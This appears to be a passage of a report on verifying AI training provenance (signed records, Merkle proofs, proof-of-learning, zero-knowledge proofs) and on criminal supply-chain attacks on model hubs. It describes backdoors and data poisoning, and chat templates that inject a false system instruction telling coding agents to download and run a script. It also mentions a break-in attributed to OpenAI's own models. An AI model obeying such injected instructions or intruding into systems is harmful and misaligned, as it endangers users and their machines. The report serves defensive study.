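| Recordings 5 and 6 | 88e1 | 13c4 |
| Recordings 5 to 8 | c650 | 9ad2 |
| Root (all eight recordings) | 47fb | e03b |

The tree's other 11 hashes stay the same, but the root no longer matches the one the developer signed. In Dahme's design, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if it is wrong. An auditor who has kept the old tree can also find the altered label quickly by comparing it with the new one from the root down. Only the half with recordings 5 to 8 differs, within that half only the pair 5 and 6, and within that pair only recording 6.

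The developer can also prove to an outsider that recording 6 belongs to the original dataset. The outsider needs the recording with its name and label, the signed root, and the hashes for recording 5, for recordings 7 and 8 together, and for recordings 1 to 4 together. The outsider hashes recording 6 and combines the result with these three hashes in turn. The final hash should match the signed root.

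The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of recordings the tree can hold. Ten levels can hold 1,024 recordings, 20 can hold just over a million and 30 can hold just over a billion, so a proof for a set of a billion takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 960 bytes, whereas the full list of a billion hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

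*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes using such proofs for the documents in a language model's training data. A developer could then show a court or an auditor that one document was in the training data without handing over the rest. The proposal is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

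### What to keep from a long run

Ideally, the record would include the complete state of the model after every training step, but for a large model this would take an impractical amount of storage. A common training method stores about 14 bytes for each weight, because it keeps a more precise copy and two running averages alongside the weight itself. One complete copy of a model with 70 billion weights is therefore about a terabyte. Saving a copy after every step of a 500,000-step run would take half a million terabytes, and hashing the copies one after another at 13 minutes each would take more than 12 years.

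Developers can instead save and hash a checkpoint at intervals. Saving one every 1,000 steps would produce 500 checkpoints in this example, or about 500 terabytes, but they could later delete most of these and keep the hashes. The record also needs the code version, the settings, the random seed and the order in which the program read the data. Someone could then try to re-run the training between two checkpoints and compare the result.

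A signed record of training can leave gaps between hashes. If malicious code alters the weights at step 1,500 and the developer next hashes the model at step 2,000, the developer will hash the altered model without noticing the change. AIBoMGen leaves a larger gap because it hashes only a training run's inputs and outputs.

### Following the records back

Suppose a hospital reports that Harbour's model often leaves collapsed lungs out of its draft reports. Harbour hires an auditor, who collects the signed record of each step. The hashes for datasets in the table are Merkle roots.

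| Step | Hash of the input | Hash of the output | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect scans | none | 3fa0 | Data team |
| Label scans | 3fa0 | 91c7 | Labelling contractor |
| Remove duplicates | 91c7 | d25e | Cleaning program |
| Train the model | 6b08 | e417 | Training system |
| Package the release | e417 | a9d3 | Release system |

1. The auditor checks the signature on each record and confirms that the signer had permission to carry out that step.
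2. She hashes the model the hospital is using and gets a9d3, so nobody has altered it since its release.
3. She works backwards through the table. The release system received the weights that came out of training, but the training system read a dataset with the hash 6b08, whereas the cleaning program had produced one with the hash d25e. Somebody changed the data between those two steps.
4. She retrieves the recorded version of the training code and finds that it matches the hash in the record, which makes altered code a less likely explanation.
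5. She hashes the dataset in storage and gets 6b08. Comparing its Merkle tree with the one saved after cleaning leads her to 212 scans whose labels went from "collapsed lung" to "normal".
6. She looks up those scans in Harbour's log of data changes, which gives the account that signed the edit, the account that approved it and the time of each.

Somebody might have edited the data by writing to the storage directly, leaving no entry in the log. The auditor would then know only which data changed and roughly when, and would have to use the storage system's access logs to work out who could have done it. A signed approval identifies only an account, which a thief may have been using. An insider with enough access could also falsify the records.

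Harbour could have automated the comparison in step 3 and run it before training began. An in-toto layout can require the data going into training to match the data that came out of cleaning. The mismatch would have stopped the training before anyone built a faulty model.

Professional auditors are starting to look for this kind of evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells them in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to verify that developers sign their weights and checkpoints, track versions and validate the files before use. Auditors should also be able to trace a model back to the code that produced it and find documented approval for its release.

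### Refusing models with poor records

Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate that examines the records before a model enters a company's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems, whereas an audit takes place after something has gone wrong. The gate first checks the file format and whether the model will load safely. It then verifies any signatures and in-toto attestations and scans the accompanying software for malicious code. Depending on the results and the company's rules, it allows the model, quarantines it for a person to review, or blocks it. It also saves the reasons for the decision.

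In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The model has no identified signer, and its format allows code to run while it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists the required fixes, such as converting it to a safer format or obtaining a signed record. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious files, staff can load the model there. If the model then unexpectedly tried to contact an outside server, the gate would block the model.

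Tan and colleagues propose an evaluation but report no results. They plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure how much delay it causes and how many harmless models it flags. They measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything could score very well on this measure, so the number of false alarms will matter just as much. They accept that scanning files cannot reliably find a backdoor in a model's learned behaviour. A backdoored model with complete, validly signed records might therefore pass the gate.

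A rule that rejects every model without training records would also block many harmless ones, because few publishers supply such records. CoSAI expects companies to build up to full records through three levels of assurance.

- **Level 1:** the developer signs the finished model as a sealed object, which ties its contents to whoever made it.
- **Level 2:** the signatures form a chain, so that a fine-tuned model's record points to the signed records of the original model and of the other materials behind it.
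- **Level 3:** the records also describe in a standard form how the developer made and tested the model, and software applies the company's rules to them automatically.

Tan and colleagues' gate would belong at level 3. NVIDIA's signatures on its published models, as the company describes them, appear to be at level 1. CoSAI doesn't estimate how much tampering each level would prevent. It also warns that companies at different levels will have to work together. If Harbour keeps full records but starts from a model whose developer signs only the finished file, Harbour's records go back only as far as that file.

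### What official guidance and law require

In May 2025, CISA and other American and allied agencies published advice on AI data security that comes close to recommending the records described here. They advise keeping a signed database in which people can add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and permanent changes should go in as new entries. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

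The agencies also recommend hashes for large public datasets that are lists of web addresses. Somebody can buy an expired domain and put different content at the listed addresses, which CISA says could poison some datasets for as little as $60. If the list's maintainer stored a hash of each original item, anyone who downloads the data later can discard items that have changed. The agencies concede that this doesn't work for pages a developer collects directly from the web, because nobody has stored a trusted original to compare them with.

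All of this advice is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The agencies refer readers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of general security controls from the American standards institute NIST, and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for assessing risks. They also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. NIST published a standard for these in 2024, and Dahme uses it in his design.

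The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own. To comply, developers must keep an audit trail, publish hashes of the model components they share, and document where they got public training data and how they used it. ETSI also recommends that they record each source's web address and when they collected the data. It doesn't ask for a signed attestation of every step, so a developer could comply by doing much less than Tan and colleagues propose.

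Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's explanation of the article includes data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers should guard against. The text, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks "where appropriate". Signed training records could be one such measure, but the article doesn't prescribe them.

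These duties do not apply yet. According to the *Article 15* page on a website that tracks the EU AI Act, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety rules. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, so companies may remain unsure what they must do even after those dates.

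### When the records are accurate and the data is poisoned

A signed record can accurately describe poisoned data. Suppose Harbour's labelling contractor had marked the collapsed lungs as normal from the start. The contractor would have signed the wrong labels, the Merkle root would have committed to them, and every hash in the auditor's table would have matched. Vandendriessche and colleagues admit that AIBoMGen would miss this, because it checks whether a dataset's structure is valid, not whether someone has corrupted its contents.

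A signed statement that the data is clean doesn't prove that it is. Sharif's sample record has an entry for poison screening, which gives the method, the date and the number of suspicious documents found (zero). A valid signature on that entry would show who reported the result, but a user would still need to know how well the screening works.

The objection is correct, so complete records do not prove that a model is safe. They are more useful once somebody has a reason to suspect particular data. ETSI wants developers to document their sources because it expects them to discover poisoned data after training, if at all.

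Suppose researchers report that a medical website carried poisoned pages for six weeks in the spring. Harbour searches its records for the web address and dates and finds that it collected 40 of the pages. It can use the same records to work out which versions of the dataset contained them, which training runs used those versions and which models those runs produced. It can then warn the affected customers and leave its other models in service. If Harbour kept a checkpoint from before the pages entered training, it may be able to restart from there instead of from the beginning.

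The records also help investigators work out who was responsible. If every hash matches from labelling to release, they can concentrate on the people who supplied and labelled the data. They can compare the accounts and times in the signatures with other evidence, such as login records or payments. A culprit who later gains access to the database can't secretly rewrite old entries to remove the traces.

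These searches are limited by what the developer stored. A search by hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss a poisoned page that another website had republished with one word changed. Harbour would need the text itself to find that copy. An ordinary Merkle proof can show that a page was in the dataset but not that it was absent. To show that a model never learned from the poisoned pages, a developer would have to let an auditor search the full list of hashes, or the data.

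## The case for re-running or proving the training

If the trainer lies or an intruder controls the training machine, a training record with a valid signature can describe a run that never happened. Some specialists therefore want a second party to check the computation itself, either by repeating some of it or by verifying a mathematical proof that the trainer did it as described.

The argument is strongest when one company trains a model for another. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that wants to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion weights on its own teaching material. The start-up can't afford the computers, so it pays another company to do the training and receives only the finished weights. The other company could add examples that spread misinformation, plant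 a backdoor that pushes a political agenda in response to certain prompts, or save money by stopping the training early.

A developer that trains its own models is in a similar position if someone may have broken into its machines. If malicious code alters the weights between two saved checkpoints, the hashes don't reveal it, but repeating that stretch of training on a clean machine would produce weights that don't match the saved ones.

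### Repeating part of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The intended uses were settling who owns a model when a thief claims to have trained it, and checking work that a developer hands out to machines it doesn't trust.

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also logs which examples the program read at each step, a hash of those examples, and the settings.
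2. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. A timestamp shows when the log existed.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether the first weights look freshly drawn. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
4. The verifier chooses some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training steps with the same examples in the same order.
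5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the next saved checkpoint and accepts the segment if the difference is below a set tolerance.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive. In the researchers' experiments, weights stopped looking freshly drawn after an average of seven training steps for one network and a single step for another. The rule about existing models is harder to satisfy, because a company that fine-tunes a model from a hub would need a log from the original developer, who may not have kept one.

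How much training a verifier can avoid repeating depends on how often the trainer saves the model. Jia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks for 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each pass. They found that saving once per pass, as many engineers already do, was frequent enough for a meaningful comparison. But each pass is then a single segment, so a verifier who checks one segment per pass repeats the whole run. Saving ten times per pass would let the verifier repeat only a tenth of the training, but would require ten times the storage. The verifier would still need nearly all the data, because over 200 passes almost every example appears in some checked segment.

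### The odds of drawing a false segment

If 10 of a run's 1,000 segments are false and the verifier picks 100 different segments at random, it has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false segment. To have a 95% chance, it would have to repeat about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

Checking a random sample of training segments is likely to catch a contractor who skips much of the work to save money, because the contractor has to falsify many segments, but it is likely to miss one small change. If one of 1,000 segments is false, checking 100 gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 950.

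The trainer must also not know in advance which segments the verifier will check. Jia and colleagues check the segments in which the weights moved furthest, rather than a random sample, because honest training usually moves the weights in small steps and a forger's shortcuts tend to cause jumps. This saves work, but the odds above don't apply to it, and a forger who knows the rule can predict which segments will be checked.

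### Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

A re-run rarely reproduces the saved weights exactly, even when everyone is honest. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

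A GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava and colleagues explain that different GPU models split the sums differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which numbers are added. Each resulting rounding difference is tiny, but the differences accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

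Jia and colleagues measured how far a model's weights end up from the originals when training is repeated, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated single training steps of ResNet-20, a small network, the difference was at most about 0.1%. When they repeated the entire run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, it was about 95%. A verifier who compared only the final weights could hardly tell an honest re-run from an unrelated model.

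The verifier therefore has to compare short segments and tolerate small differences. It will reject honest trainers if the tolerance is too strict and can miss small deliberate changes if it is too loose.

Training libraries offer a deterministic mode that removes some of the randomness. For ResNet-20, this mode reduced the difference after a full re-run from about 95% to 57% of the yardstick, but training needed far more computing resources and accuracy dropped by more than one percentage point. For the larger ResNet-50, it didn't reduce the difference. Deterministic modes also don't make results match across different types of GPU.

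Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the differences between different GPUs' results. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the finished model needs, then round after each intermediate calculation. This removes most discrepancies, but occasionally one GPU's result falls just above a rounding boundary and the other's just below. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in the doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those decisions. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training a 23-million-weight image network from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights.

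When repeating the training produces identical weights, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes and don't need a tolerance. In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole training run and saves checkpoints at the same intervals as the trainer. If the final hashes don't match, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where their hashes differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then only has to repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong. This also protects the trainer from a false accusation.

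Unlike a spot-check, this scheme catches a single altered segment. But it requires a second full training run, and the extra digits of precision make both runs slower than the low-precision training that large developers prefer. The scheme also begins only when a client suspects something, and a client whose model has a well-hidden backdoor may never suspect anything.

### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging an acceptable log would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later researchers constructed logs that passed the check with less computation, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SciCheck*. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training works.

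The original standard was also a poor fit for criminal tampering, even before anyone broke it. It was meant to stop thieves from claiming a model they hadn't paid to train, but a criminal who wants a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector may be willing to pay for extra computation. Proof-of-learning therefore looks more useful against faulty machines and lazy contractors than against a determined attacker.

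### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who need to verify one another's trained models. It combines a spot-check with a statistical test.

Before training a model, a scientist publishes a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the model's structure and the settings. During training, the scientist's program records statistics about how the weights change at each step. After each pass through the data, it publishes one hash that commits the scientist to all of that pass's checkpoints. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same blueprint to learn what normal statistics look like, then repeats ten randomly chosen segments of the first run, each 50 steps long.

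Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In some runs the scientist was honest. In others the scientist reversed the direction of some weight adjustments, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped part of the training and made up the rest of the record.

| Type of run | Share that SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|
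| Honest | 100% for two kinds of network, 95.6% for the third |
| Reversed adjustments | None |
| Corrupted training data | None |
| 10% made up | 31% to 47%, depending on the network |
| 30% made up | 2% to 4% |
| 50% made up | None |

SciCheck scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

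The spot-check accounted for nearly all of these detections. One statistic measures how consistently the adjustments point in one direction, and it reveals reversed adjustments well once there are enough of them. Reversing a share *s* of the adjustments cuts the statistic to (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal value, so reversing 10% leaves 64% and reversing 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects a run when it falls below 40% of the reference run's value, which catches the 30% reversal but usually misses the 10% one. Made-up records were even harder to detect, and none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance when the cheat copied statistics from genuine training.

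Ten segments were too few to catch small amounts of made-up training reliably. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a verifier who wants to catch 95% of runs with 10% made up should check 29 segments, which would take one to four seconds for networks this small. The complete procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, mainly because the second scientist has to train the reference model. The second scientist also uses that model to set the tolerance, by repeating segments of its training.

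The most important result for criminal tampering is that SciCheck would catch a scientist who altered one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time. The tolerance was also very loose for some runs of one network, and a segment with 15 of its 50 steps missing passed the check. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the check, and they haven't yet built the public ledger that would hold the hashes. A model with 70 billion weights is 140,000 times the size of the largest one they tried.

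### Proving every step without showing the data

To repeat a run, the verifier needs the trainer's data and intermediate weights, which a hospital or an AI company may refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The trainer writes the arithmetic of training as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the numbers. If the proof covers every step, the trainer has almost no chance of altering one without being detected.

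*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for fine-tuning. It produces a proof that the released weights came from a particular public model through a declared training procedure, using only examples from a dataset the trainer had committed to.

Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and a manifest that lists the settings, data sources and licences. The proof for each step shows that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the program calculated and applied the adjustment correctly, within small rounding limits. It also includes hashes of the model before and after the step, so the trainer can't leave a step out. The system then merges all the step proofs into one.

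To reduce the computation, Akgül and colleagues use a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per example, proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a smaller set of additional weights and 31.2 seconds for a larger one. Doubling the length of the examples raised the time for the smaller set to 40 seconds. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take almost 47 hours if the trainer proved them one after another. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop verified it in less than a fifth of a second. The proof uses slightly less precise arithmetic than ordinary training, which made the models 2% to 3% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text.

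Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today. The claim needs independent confirmation, because they don't name the model they fine-tuned or say how many weights it had. By contrast, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. They cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for the same system, for a step with just 16 examples. The LoRA shortcut probably explains some of the disagreement over feasibility, but it's impossible to tell how much without knowing the size of the model Akgül and colleagues used.

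The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proofs of training take a lot of computation because training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex than using a finished model. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves how well those exact weights score. The trainer can't adjust the model to suit the questions because the commitment comes first.

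The length of the training run doesn't affect how much computation the proof takes. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the main operations took between 41 and 59 seconds, and for a model with 13 billion it took 131 seconds. These times come from tests of separate components, so a complete proof would take longer. But this proof doesn't show how the model was trained. A backdoored model can get a good score, with no falsified results, if none of the auditor's questions contains the trigger.

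Neither kind of proof shows that the data is good. In one case study, Akgül and colleagues set a rule that medical examples could make up at most 5% of each pass, and the proof showed that the trainer kept to it. The proof relied on the dataset's labels to identify medical examples, so it would still be valid if somebody had mislabelled examples or changed their contents before the trainer committed to the dataset.

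### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave provides evidence about which program ran, using much less computation than re-running or proving the training. When a program starts inside the enclave, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret attestation key held in the hardware. An outsider checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hash with that of a program they have already reviewed. The hardware is also meant to stop the machine's administrator from reading or changing the enclave's memory while the program runs.

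The outsider has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the trainer. They also have to review the program carefully, since an enclave will attest to a malicious program as accurately as to a harmless one. The attestation covers the data only if the program checks the dataset's hash before using it.

Akgül and colleagues found that an enclave added 3% to 6% to the running time, but they put only the program that picks the examples and prepares the proof inside it, and left the large intermediate results outside. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much slower training would be if all of it ran in an enclave. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can protect the training calculations too. Srivastava and colleagues note that this slows the work but don't say by how much.

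They are more worried about the attestation keys. If an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, the attacker can sign false attestations with it, and the client loses every guarantee. A large training run may use thousands of GPUs. Physical attacks published in 2025 imply that someone with hands-on access to a server may be able to defeat these protections. Enclaves are therefore better at keeping out a remote intruder than at checking a dishonest company that owns the machines.

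### Which models are small enough

| Method | Largest model in the tests described here | Where it is practical today |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating some segments | About 23 million weights | Small models; a few segments of a large one, on the developer's own machines |
| Repeating the whole run exactly | 117 million weights | Models of about this size |
| SciCheck | 500,000 weights | Very small scientific models |
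| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Not stated | Simple statistical models, and perhaps small fine-tuning jobs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 13 billion weights, main operations only | Research prototypes, without any check on the training |
| Secure enclave | Not stated | Potentially large models, if every machine has suitable hardware |

Repeating segments is the most realistic re-running method for a large developer. In the previous section's example, a 500,000-step run had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Repeating one segment would take 0.2% of the original computation, so checking several would be feasible. An outside auditor would need a similar cluster of machines and copies of the data and the terabyte-sized checkpoints. The studies above don't give a tolerance for a model of that size, so the developer would have to work one out from its own honest re-runs.

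### Correct training on poisoned data

All these methods compare the training with what the trainer was supposed to do. Like signed records, they therefore do not detect poisoning that was in the agreed dataset from the start. They also miss malicious code in the agreed version of a training library, because an auditor who installs that version will reproduce the code's effects.

SciCheck's perfect score on corrupted data doesn't contradict this. Nguyen and colleagues gave the dishonest scientist corrupted data, while the checker repeated the segments on the clean data named in the blueprint, so the weights didn't match. If the data named in the blueprint had been corrupted, the scientist and the checker would both have trained on it, and the checker would have accepted the run.

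## Whether criminal groups change what models learn or only plant malware

Re-running a model's training, or proving how it was done, is so expensive that few organisations would do it unless somebody was likely to interfere with what the model learns. In publicly documented cases, criminals have used AI models and packages to spread ordinary malware, mostly to steal passwords. Specialists disagree about whether this pattern will continue.

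### Why theft pays better

Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of main attackers because they think tampering with a model earns too little to justify the skill it takes.

Stolen passwords, login tokens and other credentials already have a market, and a criminal can use or sell them the same day. KELA, a security company cited by Infosecurity Magazine, counted at least 347 million credentials stolen from about 3.9 million machines infected with infostealers, programs that copy credentials and send them to an attacker.

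A backdoor takes longer to make money. The criminal has to choose a profitable behaviour, train it into a model, get a suitable victim to use that model, and collect before anyone notices. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, the plan would work about one time in 16. These odds are invented, but any plan with several uncertain steps loses much of its value this way.

Tampering from the inside also requires access that is already worth money. An intruder who can edit the data behind a bank's fraud detector can probably read the bank's transaction records too. The intruder could sell those records, or encrypt them and demand a ransom, without knowing anything about machine learning.

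Banerjee and Aarne describe one scheme that might be profitable. If hedge funds rely on language models for economic analysis and trading signals, an attacker could poison a model's training so that it rates certain shares too highly. The attacker would buy those shares before the biased advice spread and sell them after the price rose. But nobody can predict how much a model's advice will affect real trades, and regulators watch for unusual market activity. The attacker would also have to time the purchases to match the attack, and simpler financial crimes take much less technical work. Repeated questioning would also reveal a constant bias towards one company fairly easily.

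Banerjee and Aarne's estimate of the skill required applies less well to models on public hubs, because they were writing about the most advanced systems, whose developers guard their training machines. A criminal can fine-tune a small open model on a rented computer and upload it without breaking into anything.

If they are right about motives, an organisation should start with general defences against malware. It would limit which packages and scripts its staff can run, keep passwords away from programs that don't need them, and replace stolen passwords quickly.

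### What the attackers altered

| Incident | What the attackers changed or added | Suspected attacker | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, December 2022 | A package that PyTorch depended on | Unclear | SSH keys, which open other machines |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | New releases of an image-recognition package | Unknown | Cryptocurrency mined on victims' computers |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two releases of a package that connects programs to AI services | The group TeamPCP | Perhaps 500,000 credentials |
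| Fake "privacy filter", May 2026 | A malicious script beside a copied model description | Possibly the group Silver Fox | Passwords and access to cryptocurrency wallets; amount unknown |
| Mir2k models, November 2026 | A malicious program inside two model files, and their chat templates | One unidentified account | Unknown |
| timdedid models, November 2026 | The chat templates of three models | Another unidentified account | Unknown |

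*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* includes the PyTorch compromise in its short list of real attacks on AI software. In both of the older incidents, malware reached developers through a package they already trusted. Developers could have blocked the substitutes by recording the hash of each approved package and setting their software to refuse anything else.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March, attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which contained code for stealing credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) links the attack to TeamPCP and reports that LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, traced the break-in to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner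 it used when preparing releases, according to VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early, unconfirmed estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the malicious code appeared only in the finished packages, not in LiteLLM's public source code. Automatically comparing each package with its source would therefore have revealed it. Users who had set their programs to use only an older version would not have received it.

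In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account named Open-OSS copied the model's description almost word for word and told users to run a set-up script. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on Windows the script installed an infostealer that took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and accounts for the chat service Discord. HiddenLayer, which identified the attack on 7 May, found six more repositories with a similar script.

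The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are weak evidence of the number of victims. The evidence linking the attack to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, is also weak. A server the attackers used also delivered a program that contacted a machine from an earlier campaign involving the group's malware. HiddenLayer called the campaigns "possibly linked". Checking the publisher's identity or reading the script before running it would have exposed the fake.

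The November attacks came closer to changing a model's behaviour. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious models, all in GGUF, the common format for quantised models. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 (2026) says the count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models two days later.

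HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news digest, reports that the account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, altered so that they rarely refuse requests, on 14 and 16 November. Each file contained a Windows trojan (malware inside something that looks useful) in a part that model-running software ignores. On 26 November the account changed both models' chat templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run. Running the command started the trojan, which could copy saved passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency.

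Users who only chatted with the model were not infected, and people who downloaded it before 26 November received a template without the command. Düzgün writes of more than 2,400 "victims" in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, so the number of people affected could be much smaller.

The timdedid account targeted coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and can run commands on the user's computer. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did.

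A signature would not have stopped either account, because the criminals could have signed their own models. Inspecting the files and templates would have helped. Re-running the training or searching the training data would have found nothing wrong, since the attackers are not known to have hidden anything in what the models learned.

Other attacks on Hugging Face have even less to do with models. In January 2026 criminals used it simply to store Android malware for a fake antivirus app, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. Criminals were not behind the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI attributed to its own models, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec's *OpenAI and Hugging Face, Accelerating EDR Evasion, Google's Mantis*.

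### Why loading a model can run a program

Model weights are only numbers, so loading them should not require running any code from the file. Pickle files are riskier because Python's designers meant the format to save almost any object a program has in memory. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions make Python call a named function. These calls normally recreate the weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch's traditional file format contains a pickle, so it carries the same risk.

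A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor, or block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program as Mir2k did. GGUF also stores its weights as plain numbers, but software that runs GGUF models ignores anything after the last tensor.

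Safetensors protects only the weights file, not the scripts or chat templates that come with it. The script in the fake privacy filter would have been just as dangerous beside a safetensors file. The format also doesn't prevent a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

### What file scanners look for

Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions that could do harm, such as those that start other programs. Antivirus software looks for patterns from known malware. Düzgün's tool, GGUF Radar, checks for data after the last tensor and for suspicious instructions in the template.

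A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions will miss any that its makers left off. A stricter scanner could accept only the functions that ordinary models need. It would catch more attacks, but it would also flag harmless models built in unusual ways.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that Picklescan had missed. Loading one gave an outsider control of the computer, and screenshots suggest the models had been on the site for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. Karlo Zanki, who found them for the security company ReversingLabs, thought they looked like a test of a new method, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. They are therefore weak evidence of what criminals do, but they show that a dangerous file can pass a scan.

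### Why malicious chat templates are hard to spot

The software that runs a model applies the model's chat template before every reply. For GGUF models, much of this software runs the template in a restricted environment that blocks the usual tricks for reaching the operating system.

The November templates added a few sentences to the conversation. The attackers relied on the model to follow those sentences and on the user or the coding agent to run the resulting command, so the templates didn't need to reach the operating system themselves. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions would find none in a template like this, and antivirus software would find no known malware.

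Many harmless templates also add instructions, such as how the model should use its tools. A scanner therefore has to interpret these instructions, which is harder than checking whether a file calls a forbidden function.

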